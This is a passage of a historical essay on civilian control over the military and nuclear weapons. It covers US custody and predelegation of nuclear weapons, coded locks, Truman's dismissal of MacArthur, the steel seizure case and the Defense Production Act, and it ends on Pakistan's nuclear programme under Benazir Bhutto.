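The transfer began with the Korean War. In the summer of 1950 Truman let the armed forces store bombs without their capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, so that in a crisis fast aircraft would have to bring only the capsules. On April 6, 1951, five days before he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur from command in the Far East, he approved the first transfer of capsules. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, had found out about the request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided by the time he saw Dean that afternoon. A small number of weapons went to an Air Force unit on Guam. Dean left the meeting believing that Truman would consult the commission before using them, but he had no power to require it.

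President Eisenhower went much further. In 1953 he allowed more capsules to be kept with the bombs overseas. From 1955, the only weapons at bases and on ships that he kept in civilian custody were those more powerful than 600 kilotons, about forty times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The commission sent civilian custodians with them. The secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, complained that a civilian aboard an ammunition ship, however well disguised, could reveal its cargo to an enemy. The commission then appointed the base commanders and ships' captains as its custodians, so the officer who might use a weapon also guarded it for the commission. Eisenhower ended this arrangement in February 1959, when about 82 percent of the stockpile was in military hands. President Johnson transferred the last weapons in 1967, which saved the commission 36 posts and $293,000 a year.

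Eisenhower had practical reasons for giving up the civilian custody that Truman had defended. The stockpile grew from 438 weapons in mid-1951 to 12,305 in mid-1959, and the Soviet Union acquired the means to destroy bombers on the ground. A practice alert in June 1955 showed serious delays in releasing weapons to the armed forces. With the earlier bombs, one agency could hold the capsule of nuclear material and another the rest. Engineers then designed sealed weapons that permanently contained their nuclear material, which removed the last physical basis for divided custody.

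After the transfers, an officer with a complete weapon no longer needed anyone else's cooperation to use it. Presidents had to rely on officers' obedience or find another physical barrier. Roswell Gilpatrick, President Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, denied in 1961 that the transfers had eroded civilian control. He was right in law, because the secretary of defense was also a civilian and only the president could authorize use.

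### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack on Washington, and must never work without that order, whether through an accident, a theft or a commander's own decision. Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma" in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of American nuclear command.

Some invented figures show how the two demands conflict. Suppose that two officers must both act before a weapon can fire, and that each receives and carries out a genuine order 95 percent of the time. The order succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. If either officer could fire the weapon alone, the order would fail only when both failed, and the probability of success would rise to 1 − (0.05 × 0.05), or 99.75 percent. Now suppose that each officer has one chance in a thousand of acting without an order. The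 chance that the weapon fires without an order is one in a million if both must act, and about two in a thousand if either can act alone. These calculations assume that the officers err independently, but one false radar warning could deceive both.

Engineers faced the same conflict when designing the weapons themselves. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The early warheads on the Navy's Polaris missiles had the opposite problem. Eric Schlosser reports in *Command and Control* (2013) that a mechanism meant to prevent accidental explosions corroded, and that perhaps three-quarters of the warheads would have failed when fired.

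Feaver distinguished delegative control, in which civilians leave weapons and discretion with the armed forces, from assertive control, in which civilians keep the ability to intervene in operations and rely on physical barriers. Delegative control favors ensuring that weapons can always be used when ordered, while assertive control favors ensuring that they are never used by accident or without authorization. He expected delegation when a force was vulnerable and had to act quickly, and assertive control when civilians distrusted their officers. American practice fits this only in part, because presidents adopted both kinds of control for different weapons within a few years of each other.

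### Eisenhower's advance permission

Predelegation is advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances without a new order. Under official policy in 1956, only the president could grant it. Eisenhower first gave it for the air defense of the United States, where a commander might have only minutes to shoot at incoming bombers. On May 22, 1957, he signed a broader authorization. Officials then spent more than two years turning it into instructions for commanders, which he approved in late 1959.

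*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reproduces a partly censored text of the instructions and sets out their conditions. The recipients included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked the United States with nuclear weapons or attacked major American forces abroad, and they had no time or no means to reach the president. The permission lasted only until they could reach him or his legal successor. The instructions excluded minor clashes but did not require that the attack on forces abroad be nuclear. If Soviet armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, and the commander in Europe could not reach the president in time, he could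 have used nuclear weapons first.

Some commands faced further limits. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* let the commander use his delegated authority only if approved procedures had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States and he could not reach the Joint Chiefs. The parallel order for the Atlantic command required its commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

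Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions himself. He worried that a loose phrase would let commanders assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he thought extending it to local commanders would go too far. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that the instructions would leak and that allied governments would respond by restricting American forces on their soil. Eisenhower responded by limiting the document to six or seven senior commanders, each of whom would certify that he had shown it to nobody else.

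Historians reported in the early 1980s that such instructions had existed, but the first documents did not appear until the National Security Archive announced their release in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). An elected president had made the decision and carefully set its terms, which satisfies one part of civilian control. But the public he answered to could not judge the decision because it did not know about it.

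Eisenhower trusted his commanders to respect the limits, and he was willing to overrule them when they could reach him. In the summer of 1958 he ordered some of them not to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the Taiwan Strait, The New York Sun reported from declassified Air Force records. His successors were less comfortable with the instructions. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned the new president that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the White House. Kennedy still seems to have left the instructions in force. In 1968 Johnson narrowed them so that they no longer allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

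### LeMay's policy

The instructions relied on commanders to wait for the stated conditions. A famous story suggests that General Curtis LeMay, who built up Strategic Air Command between 1948 and 1957, did not intend to wait. In 1957 Robert Sprague, an industrialist who was helping to lead a secret review of American defenses for Eisenhower, pointed out to LeMay that a surprise attack would catch most of the bombers on the ground. LeMay reportedly replied that American aircraft were watching the Soviet Union constantly, and that if he saw the Russians massing their planes he would destroy them before they took off. He answered "It's my policy" when Sprague objected that this was not national policy.

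The journalist Fred Kaplan published the exchange in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). His account relies on Sprague's memory about a quarter of a century later, as do later books that repeat it. Some accounts date the conversation to September 1957, but by then LeMay had left Strategic Air Command to become the Air Force's vice chief of staff and could no longer have given such an order himself. A naval officer's notes from a 1954 briefing show LeMay predicting that the United States would strike first if pushed far enough, but he was speaking of a national decision. The two sources make it likely that LeMay favored striking first on warning, but they are weak evidence that he would have done so against a president's wishes.

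The story matters even if Sprague embellished it, because by 1957 little except obedience kept the command from attacking on its own. It had the aircraft, the crews, many complete weapons and much of the intelligence that would show whether an attack was coming. A president who heard from his commander that Soviet bombers were about to take off would have had little time to check.

### The first integrated war plan

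Until 1960 the Air Force and the Navy made separate plans for nuclear war, and some of their targets overlapped. Eisenhower ordered a single plan, and officers at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha wrote most of it. The plan, called the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), took effect in the spring of 1961.

With full preparation, American forces would have sent between 3,200 and 3,400 nuclear weapons, depending on the account, against slightly more than 1,000 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Forces on constant alert could have delivered about 1,450 of these weapons. Daniel Ellsberg, who was a Pentagon consultant at the time, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Joint Chiefs expected 275 million immediate deaths in the Soviet Union and China, rising to 325 million within six months.

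The Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy on the plan in September 1961, and the political scientist Scott Sagan published the text of the briefing in 1987. It listed 14 options, which differed mainly in how many hours the forces had had to prepare and therefore in how many weapons they could launch. Kennedy could in principle hold back some strikes, but the chiefs warned him that planners had designed the attack to be carried out as a whole and that leaving out any category of target would weaken it. Kaplan describes an earlier meeting at which General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked whether the United States could spare China if China was not in the war. General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor in Omaha, said that it could, but that he hoped nobody would think of it because it would ruin the plan. Shoup replied that killing 300 million Chinese in a war that might not be theirs was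 not the American way.

The president had formal authority over every decision, but his real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, was little more than the power to say yes or no and to choose when. He could approve the one proposal in front of him or guess at an alternative that nobody had prepared. The planners could answer that improvising during an attack would cost lives and might leave Soviet missiles intact, and that a simple plan was easier to carry out once communications began to fail. Those are serious reasons to practice a few options in advance, but they do not explain why the most readily available option included strikes on China.

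Civilians regained some choice by acquiring their own knowledge of the war plan. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, brought in analysts who examined the plan in detail, and the 1962 version separated attacks on Soviet forces, on cities and on China from one another. But President Nixon still complained that he had only massive options, and in January 1974 he signed a directive asking for smaller ones. Planning took years, so each president largely inherited the choices that officers had prepared under his predecessor.

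### Coded locks

According to the Pentagon's official history, the Defense Department had won custody of nuclear weapons by 1961 but was about to lose the fight over who controlled them. Congress pressed for tighter control and was more concerned about allied soldiers than American generals. NATO kept some allied aircraft on alert, loaded with complete American bombs and ready to take off within 15 minutes. Some allied missiles carried American warheads and needed two keys to launch, one of which an American officer held.

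American law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. The Pentagon said that allies did not possess them, because an ally would have to use force against an American guard to take one. Members of the joint congressional committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield, toured the bases in late 1960 and were not convinced. They pointed out that the Pentagon had promised in 1958 to keep nuclear components apart from the aircraft, and that it had told Congress about the new alert procedures only after they had begun. They proposed fitting every American weapon in NATO Europe with a permissive action link.

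A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code released by higher authority. A guard, an allied pilot or a thief could therefore possess the weapon without being able to use it, though he would still have its nuclear material. Later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The lock does not prevent every accident, since fire or impact can affect other parts of the weapon, and it does not stop a commander who already has the code from using the weapon.

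In April 1962 Kennedy released more weapons for allied forces and told the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon to develop the locks as quickly as possible. In June he extended the program to weapons that American units held for NATO. The locks let him send out more weapons while tightening control over them. Some officers disliked them because a weapon would be useless when it was needed most if its code failed to arrive. The services adopted the locks at different speeds. The Navy's missile submarines had no comparable device until the 1990s and relied instead on procedures that required several officers to act together.

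### Were the codes all zeros?

In 2004 Bruce Blair, an arms control researcher who had been a launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed that Strategic Air Command had circumvented a related set of locks, on the Minuteman missiles in underground silos in the American interior. McNamara had wanted coded locks on these missiles to prevent an unauthorized launch. According to Blair, the command installed the equipment but set every code to all zeros, and the launch checklist required crews to check that no other digit had been entered. He said the command began using real codes only in 1977. McNamara was outraged when Blair told him.

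The Air Force denied this in a written answer to Congress that became public in 2014, saying that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair stood by his account. He was describing a checklist he had used himself, which makes him a better witness than Sprague, though he was also campaigning for tighter control and recalling events from thirty years before. The two statements may be compatible if the command had not yet put the coded system into operation, since crews could then have kept the dials at zero without any code "enabling" a missile. Only the technical orders of the time could settle the matter.

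Even by Blair's account, one officer could not have launched a missile alone. Two officers in a control center had to turn keys together, and normally the crew of a second center had to agree. Blair's claim casts doubt on whether a secretary of defense could know that the armed forces were using a device he had ordered. McNamara could insist that the equipment be installed, but he depended on the people in Omaha to tell him how they had set it.

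### When the president is the danger

All these measures guard against officers who act without an order, but they do not protect the public from a president who gives a reckless one. An officer who launches on a genuine presidential order has met both demands, "always" and "never". In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him, because it held that a launch officer did not need to know this.

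In the summer of 1974, President Nixon was about to lose office over the Watergate scandal, and people around him described him as drinking and despondent. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that commanders should not carry out unusual White House orders without first checking with Schlesinger. In later versions of the story, the instruction covers nuclear orders and names Secretary of State Henry Kissinger as a second person to consult.

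Newspapers reported Schlesinger's precautions within weeks of Nixon's resignation on August 9, and Schlesinger broadly confirmed them in later years. But the first reports concerned military orders outside the normal chain of command, and the claim that the precautions covered nuclear orders appears mainly in later accounts. No written instruction has surfaced, and it is unclear whether commanders below the Joint Chiefs ever heard of the precautions. Orders to the armed forces ordinarily passed through Schlesinger's civilian office, so he could properly ask to see them, but he would have exceeded his authority if he had told officers to disregard a valid presidential order until he agreed.

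General Mark Milley's conduct in January 2021 is better documented. *Peril* (2021), by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, describes it. On January 8, two days after supporters of President Trump attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi telephoned Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley then called in the senior officers of the Pentagon command center that relays such orders. He went over the procedure, told them that he was part of it, and asked each officer to confirm that they understood.

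Milley told the Senate that September that he had been reviewing existing procedure. He said he had told Pelosi that the president alone could order a launch but did not carry it out alone, and that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He also acknowledged that he was outside the chain of command. Under American law, the chairman is the president's principal military adviser and has no command over forces. Pentagon rules do place him in the chain of communication, so the officers would have expected to include him. *Peril* leaves unclear whether he was only reminding them of this rule or telling them to do nothing until he consented, which would have given him a veto that no law provides.

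People who defend such checks point out that a president can order a nuclear attack within minutes without anyone's agreement, while impeachment and removal for incapacity take days at best. Officers must refuse a plainly illegal order, and an unprovoked nuclear strike by a president trying to stay in office would very probably be one. A short delay while someone confirms the order does little harm when no attack is under way.

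Alexander Vindman, a retired Army officer who had testified against Trump in his first impeachment, disagreed and called on Milley to resign, saying he had usurped civilian authority. On this view, letting a general add himself to the procedure because he distrusts one president sets a dangerous precedent for another general to do so because he dislikes a president's peace policy. A secret check also leaves voters and Congress unable to tell whether officers are protecting the law or replacing it with their own judgment. An adversary who suspects the armed forces might not carry out an order also has less reason to fear retaliation.

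The two sides disagree more about who may require a second opinion than about the second opinion itself. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that, before any first use of nuclear weapons, the secretary of defense should certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was lawful. The rule would not apply when the country was already under nuclear attack, so it would do little to weaken the "always" requirement that weapons be usable when ordered. A determined president could still appoint compliant officials, and lawyers would argue over whether Congress can limit the commander-in-chief this way. But any officials who refused would be civilians acting under a published rule, and officers in the command center would know in advance whose consent they needed.

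## The Korean War: Truman's dismissal of MacArthur and seizure of the steel mills

In April 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the American and United Nations forces in Korea, and the dismissal held despite a public outcry. In April 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no authority to do so.

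### The order MacArthur ignored

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. MacArthur turned the war around in September with a landing at Inchon, behind the North Korean lines, and then advanced toward China. Washington had told him to be cautious near the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, but he pushed on quickly, according to the Miller Center's *Truman relieves MacArthur of command*. In November a large Chinese army attacked and drove his forces back south. The administration feared a wider war with China and perhaps the Soviet Union, so it decided to keep the war inside Korea, but MacArthur wanted to blockade and bomb China.

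MacArthur had already disagreed publicly with the administration. In August 1950 Truman made him withdraw a message to a veterans' organization because parts of it contradicted American policy on Formosa, now Taiwan. In early December MacArthur told journalists that the limits on the war were handicapping him. On December 6 Truman ordered officials across the government, including commanders overseas, to get their departments' approval for all but routine statements on foreign or military policy. The order did not name MacArthur.

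The Truman Library (1951) lists the documents that the White House released to justify the dismissal. On March 20, 1951, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur that Truman was about to announce that the United Nations was willing to discuss a settlement. On March 24, MacArthur issued a statement that belittled China's capacity for modern war, suggested that attacks on its coast and inland bases could cause its military collapse, and offered to meet the enemy commander. Truman dropped his announcement, and the Joint Chiefs reminded MacArthur of the December order. On April 5, Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, read out a letter in which MacArthur supported using Chinese Nationalist troops from Formosa and wrote that there was "no substitute for victory."

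MacArthur said that he had merely answered a letter from Congressman Martin. This defense has some merit, because Congress is also a civilian authority and needs candid advice from officers. But Martin was looking for arguments against the president's policy, and no one in Congress had asked for MacArthur's March 24 statement. A commander who publicly contradicts his government's war aims also gives the enemy reason to doubt any offer the government makes.

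### Why the dismissal held

On April 6 Truman called in four advisers: George Marshall, now secretary of defense; Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Averell Harriman, a White House aide; and General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Truman wrote in his diary that he had already decided MacArthur must go but did not tell them. In the entry for April 7, reproduced in *Truman's Diary Entries, 6-7 Apr 1951*, he wrote that all four advised dismissal. But *President Truman's relief of General Douglas MacArthur*, an encyclopedia account, reports that Marshall and Bradley still opposed it that day.

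The Joint Chiefs met on April 8 and agreed that dismissing MacArthur was desirable on military grounds. They wanted a commander who sympathized with the policy of limiting the war and would respond to instructions from Washington. They also worried that if he stayed, many Americans would conclude that "civil authorities no longer controlled the military." Their support protected Truman, since few voters would have taken his word over MacArthur's on strategy. By contrast, in Berlin in 1917 the army and navy chiefs had united against the chancellor.

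Truman also had a successor in place. Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway had led the ground forces in Korea since December, while MacArthur directed the war from Tokyo, and Ridgway's troops had retaken Seoul in March. Truman ordered MacArthur to hand over his commands "effective at once" (quoted in RealClearHistory's *Detailed Look at Events That Led to MacArthur's Dismissal*, 2019). MacArthur was as much a national hero as Hindenburg had been, but replacing him took almost no time. He had been much harder to punish the previous autumn, when he had just won at Inchon and China's intervention had not yet proved his judgment wrong.

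The government handled the announcement badly. Truman wanted Frank Pace, the secretary of the Army, to tell MacArthur in person, but a communications failure kept the message from reaching Pace. Fearing a leak, the White House called in reporters at one in the morning on April 11, and MacArthur learned of his dismissal from the news. He still gave up his commands at once. He later told senators that the president had complete authority to relieve an officer and did not have to give a reason.

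Two Senate committees questioned MacArthur, Marshall and the Joint Chiefs, among others, in May and June. MacArthur had claimed that the chiefs shared his views on the war, and they contradicted him one after another. Bradley said that extending the war to China would mean fighting the "wrong enemy." The committees held the hearings behind closed doors and published transcripts with the secret passages removed. In one removed passage, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, said that a campaign against China would leave too few bombers to deter the Soviet Union. The historian H. W. Brands argues in *The General vs. the President* (2016) that such testimony turned senators against MacArthur's strategy even though the public could not read it. The committees never formally condemned the dismissal.

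Gallup found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed Truman's dismissal of MacArthur and roughly a quarter supported it. Millions turned out for MacArthur's parade in New York, and leading Republicans discussed impeachment. The effect on Truman's approval rating is harder to measure, because it was already in the mid-twenties when he acted, according to RealClearHistory's *Truman Sacks MacArthur to Stop WW III* (2018). It fell to 22 percent in February 1952, but by then the stalemated war and corruption scandals were also hurting him.

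Truman relied on the prestige of other generals to overcome MacArthur's, much as Bethmann had used Hindenburg's name against the Reichstag in 1916. The Joint Chiefs backed Truman throughout, but defending his policy drew them into party politics. Senator Robert Taft, a leading Republican, said he no longer accepted them as experts.

### The steel dispute

During the war the government controlled wages and prices. The steelworkers' union wanted a raise when its contract ran out at the end of 1951, and Truman asked it to keep working while a federal board studied the claim. In March 1952 the board recommended raising pay by 17.5 cents an hour in stages, along with other benefits. The companies said they could not afford this unless they could raise the price of steel by about $12 a ton, but the price controllers would allow only about $3. The union called a strike for April 9.

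Truman could have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, under which a court could order the strikers back to work for 80 days. Congress had passed it over his veto, and Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes its reputation as an anti-labor law. Truman also objected that the union had already worked for 99 days without a contract, and that the Act required a board of inquiry before anyone could go to court, so the furnaces might go cold in the meantime.

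On the evening of April 8, Truman announced on radio and television that he was ordering Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of the mills. Little changed, because the companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government and the workers stayed at their jobs. The government had legal possession of the mills but could make steel only as long as both groups cooperated. On April 29 a federal judge, David Pine, ruled the seizure illegal, and the workers began walking out within hours. They returned after an appeals court suspended the ruling.

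### Why the plea of wartime need failed

The government's lawyers did not claim that any statute authorized the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Black (1952) summarized their argument that the president's powers as chief executive and commander-in-chief allowed him to seize the mills to avert a national catastrophe. Steel went into nearly every weapon, and Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett swore that a stoppage would endanger the troops. But one of the government's lawyers had hurt the case before Judge Pine by saying that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power in an emergency.

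On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, although he or Franklin Roosevelt had appointed every justice. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Commanding the armed forces did not entitle him to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize property in labor disputes. Other laws allowed seizure under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. It called the procedure in one of these laws, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

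That admission hurt the government's case because it showed that Congress had considered emergencies and chosen a slower method. The government also struggled to argue that only a seizure could keep the mills open, since Truman had not used the Taft–Hartley procedure.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two colleagues thought the emergency justified the seizure. Vinson stressed that Truman had reported it to Congress the next day and promised to accept whatever Congress decided. Congress did nothing, and Vinson argued that a president must be able to keep defense programs running until it acts. This is the strongest case for Truman, but it would let a president keep a seized industry for as long as Congress remained divided.

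The ruling was narrower than the vote suggests. According to Fisher in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only Black and William Douglas insisted that a president must always have specific authority to seize property. The other seven justices, including the three dissenters, therefore left open some possibility that a president could act without it in an emergency. Truman might have won if Congress had never legislated on the subject.

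### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion than on Black's. As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft factory during a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* he wrote that anyone who had advised a president would know that undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers." He sorted presidential acts by how they relate to the will of Congress.

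A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, authorized Truman's transfer of nuclear capsules to the Air Force in April 1951. A court can stop an authorized act only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power to do it.

When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight." His example was Abraham Lincoln, who at the start of the Civil War suspended the right to challenge detention in court. The Constitution allows suspension in a rebellion but does not say who may order it, and Congress later approved what Lincoln had done. Jackson thought such cases would depend more on events than on legal theory.

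A president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and Jackson placed the steel seizure in this category. To win such a case, a president must show that the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot restrict. Presidents have rarely succeeded, but in 2015 the Supreme Court upheld a president's refusal to follow a statute about how passports should record births in Jerusalem, because the power to recognize foreign governments belongs to the president alone.

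Jackson also explained that commanding the army did not give Truman authority to seize the mills, because the Constitution did not make the president "Commander-in-Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants." Truman had sent troops to Korea without asking Congress to declare war, and Jackson feared that if doing so gave him control over industry, presidents could expand their power at home by sending troops abroad. MacArthur's dismissal did not raise this problem, because choosing who leads an army in the field is close to the center of a commander-in-chief's job and no statute prohibited it.

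The strike began as soon as the Court ruled and lasted 53 days. Truman asked Congress for authority to seize the mills again, but the Senate urged him to use Taft–Hartley, and he refused. In late July the companies and the union settled for a raise of 16 cents an hour, and the government let the price of steel rise by $5.20 a ton. Lovett said no enemy could have crippled production so badly. The army in Korea still held its line, so his forecast to the courts probably overstated the immediate danger.

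### Neustadt on the limits of command

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Truman's White House, used both episodes in *Presidential Power* (1960) to argue that presidents get most of what they want by persuading people who have power of their own. He recalled Truman predicting that Dwight Eisenhower would sit in the president's office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen.

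Neustadt thought that people carry out a presidential order without further argument only when five conditions hold: they are sure the president himself gave it, they understand what he wants, the order is public, they control everything they need to carry it out, and they do not doubt his right to give it. His third case was Eisenhower's decision in 1957 to send troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation. Dilettante Scholar (2010), in a summary of the chapter, stresses that in all three cases the president turned to command only after gentler methods had failed, and that he did not achieve his larger aim in any of them.

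MacArthur's dismissal met all five conditions. Truman signed the order, its meaning was plain, and he announced it to the press. MacArthur could comply simply by handing over his commands, and nobody in the army doubted the president's right to take them away. The December 1950 order was weaker on the first three conditions. It reached MacArthur as a general instruction to the whole government, left him some room to decide which statements were routine, and was not public. He could therefore ignore it without open defiance.

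Neustadt's list only partly explains why the order dismissing MacArthur worked when the December order had not. It is also easier to enforce an order that removes someone from his job than one that tells him how to do it. The December order required MacArthur to restrain himself every day. The dismissal would have taken effect even if he had protested, because it required only that the staff in Tokyo start taking orders from Ridgway.

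The order to seize the steel mills was clear and public and came from Truman himself, but it did not meet the other two conditions. Sawyer could put up notices at the mills but needed managers and workers to produce anything, and the companies' lawyers went to a judge the same evening. Even within the government, Truman could not get everything he wanted. He intended Sawyer to raise wages in the seized mills to push the companies into a settlement, but Sawyer disliked the task and delayed, and on May 3 the Supreme Court barred any change in pay until it had decided the case.

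The results also support Neustadt's description of command as a painful last resort. Dismissing MacArthur kept the war limited, but the fighting went on for two years after truce talks began in July 1951. Seizing the steel mills postponed the strike by eight weeks and left future presidents with an unfavorable precedent.

Neustadt's sample exaggerates the difficulty, though, because he chose famous confrontations, which leave out most orders that people quietly obey. Presidents also issue many orders that carry out what Congress intended, and *The Dual Executive* compares this role to an administrator's or clerk's. Such orders fall into Jackson's first category and usually do a president far less political damage.

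### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in the first months of the Korean War, and three parts of it remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and allows voluntary agreements among companies.

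Under Title I, an agency gives its order a priority rating, and a supplier that cannot fill all its orders on time must fill the rated ones first. Suppose a factory can make 100 engines this month and has promised 80 to airlines and 20 to the Air Force. If the Pentagon places a rated order for another 50, the factory delivers 70 engines to the military and 30 to the airlines, which wait for the remaining 50. The Act protects the factory from lawsuits over the delay. Managers who willfully refuse the order risk a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The factory must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the makers of the engine parts move the Pentagon's order forward too.

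The Act does not clearly let the government make that factory build a different engine. Federal regulations allow a supplier to reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. But Title I lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks necessary, and a government lawyer could argue that this covers converting a plant. In March 2020 President Trump told officials to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, which it had never produced. The company was already preparing to build them with a specialist firm, so no court had to decide whether he could force it to. In 2026 the Pentagon raised the question again by threatening to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic.

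The president has wide discretion over when to use Title I, because he need only consider it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The Congressional Research Service describes a further test, under which the material must be scarce and essential, and defense needs must be impossible to meet otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Under the statute, this test applies to controls on how a material is distributed in the general market, not to every priority order.

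In 1953 Congress let the Defense Production Act's powers to requisition property, control wages and prices, and settle labor disputes expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act therefore no longer contains the seizure procedure that Truman's lawyers had found too slow, although a separate provision of the 1948 draft law still lets a president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory defense order. Presidents can now use the Act for more purposes. Levin (2025) told Congress that it had broadened the definition of national defense and made energy a strategic material under Title I. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes the result as a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. Trump's recent uses of the Act are closer to subsidy than to compulsion. In June 2026 he authorized voluntary agreements to increase munitions production, and in October he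 made financial incentives for oil projects possible.

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress let the temporary provisions lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. After two short renewals, they were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the stopgap spending law that Trump signed on September 2, moved the date to December 11. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that Congress had not passed another stopgap by December 3. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, but by August no senator had introduced a companion bill. If the Act lapses again, the government will lose its power to demand priority under Title I,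 but the provisions on voluntary agreements and protection from lawsuits will remain in force.

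## Pakistan's nuclear programme and the Khan network

Truman could dismiss MacArthur, and the Supreme Court could overrule Truman, partly because the facts of both disputes were public. In Pakistan, the army and a few senior officials kept the nuclear weapons program so secret that elected prime ministers struggled to find out what it was doing. That secrecy also protected A.Q. Khan, the metallurgist who ran the country's uranium enrichment plant, while he supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

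### Bhutto and the program

A civilian, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started the program. He had wanted a bomb since the 1960s, but the political scientist C. Christine Fair notes that he had to wait until 1972, after defeat by India had ended military rule. General Zia ul-Haq overthrew him in 1977, and the program stayed under military rule until Zia died in an air crash in August 1988. Elections that November made Bhutto's daughter Benazir prime minister.

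Benazir Bhutto took office on the army's terms. According to a CIA document from November 1988, described in The News' *Benazir courted generals in 1988 reveal CIA documents*, she had assured the generals that she would not touch their budget, challenge their policy on Afghanistan or slow the nuclear program. She also told American diplomats that she distrusted Ghulam Ishaq Khan, a veteran official who had helped oversee the program since the 1970s, but would support him for president if the army insisted. He became president and, under the constitution as Zia had amended it, could dismiss her government. He and the army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, jointly controlled the program.

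Bhutto tried to get around them. Dawn's *A leaf from history* describes how she went directly to the chairman of the atomic energy commission, who introduced her to A.Q. Khan, and asked the chairman to report to her daily. The president was furious. She visited Washington in June 1989. According to a widely repeated account, the CIA director briefed her there on Pakistan's program and showed her a model of its bomb. Dawn reports, as hearsay, that she had asked for the briefing because nobody in Pakistan would give her one.

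How much Bhutto already knew is disputed. Beg later insisted that she had taken part in the main decisions. She also had a reason to keep her distance, because American law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device. On the same visit she assured Congress that Pakistan neither had a bomb nor intended to make one. Seymour Hersh, in *On the Nuclear Edge* (1993), reported that by the spring of 1990 senior American analysts suspected she had been cut out of nuclear planning or "had chosen to remove herself" from it. She clearly knew that a weapons program existed, since she had promised not to slow it. The evidence that she could not direct it, or check what its managers told her, is much stronger than the evidence that she knew nothing.

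President Ghulam Ishaq Khan dismissed Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto in August 1990. Two months later the United States stopped most of its aid to Pakistan because of the nuclear programme, so her successors had to manage the consequences of decisions she had not controlled.

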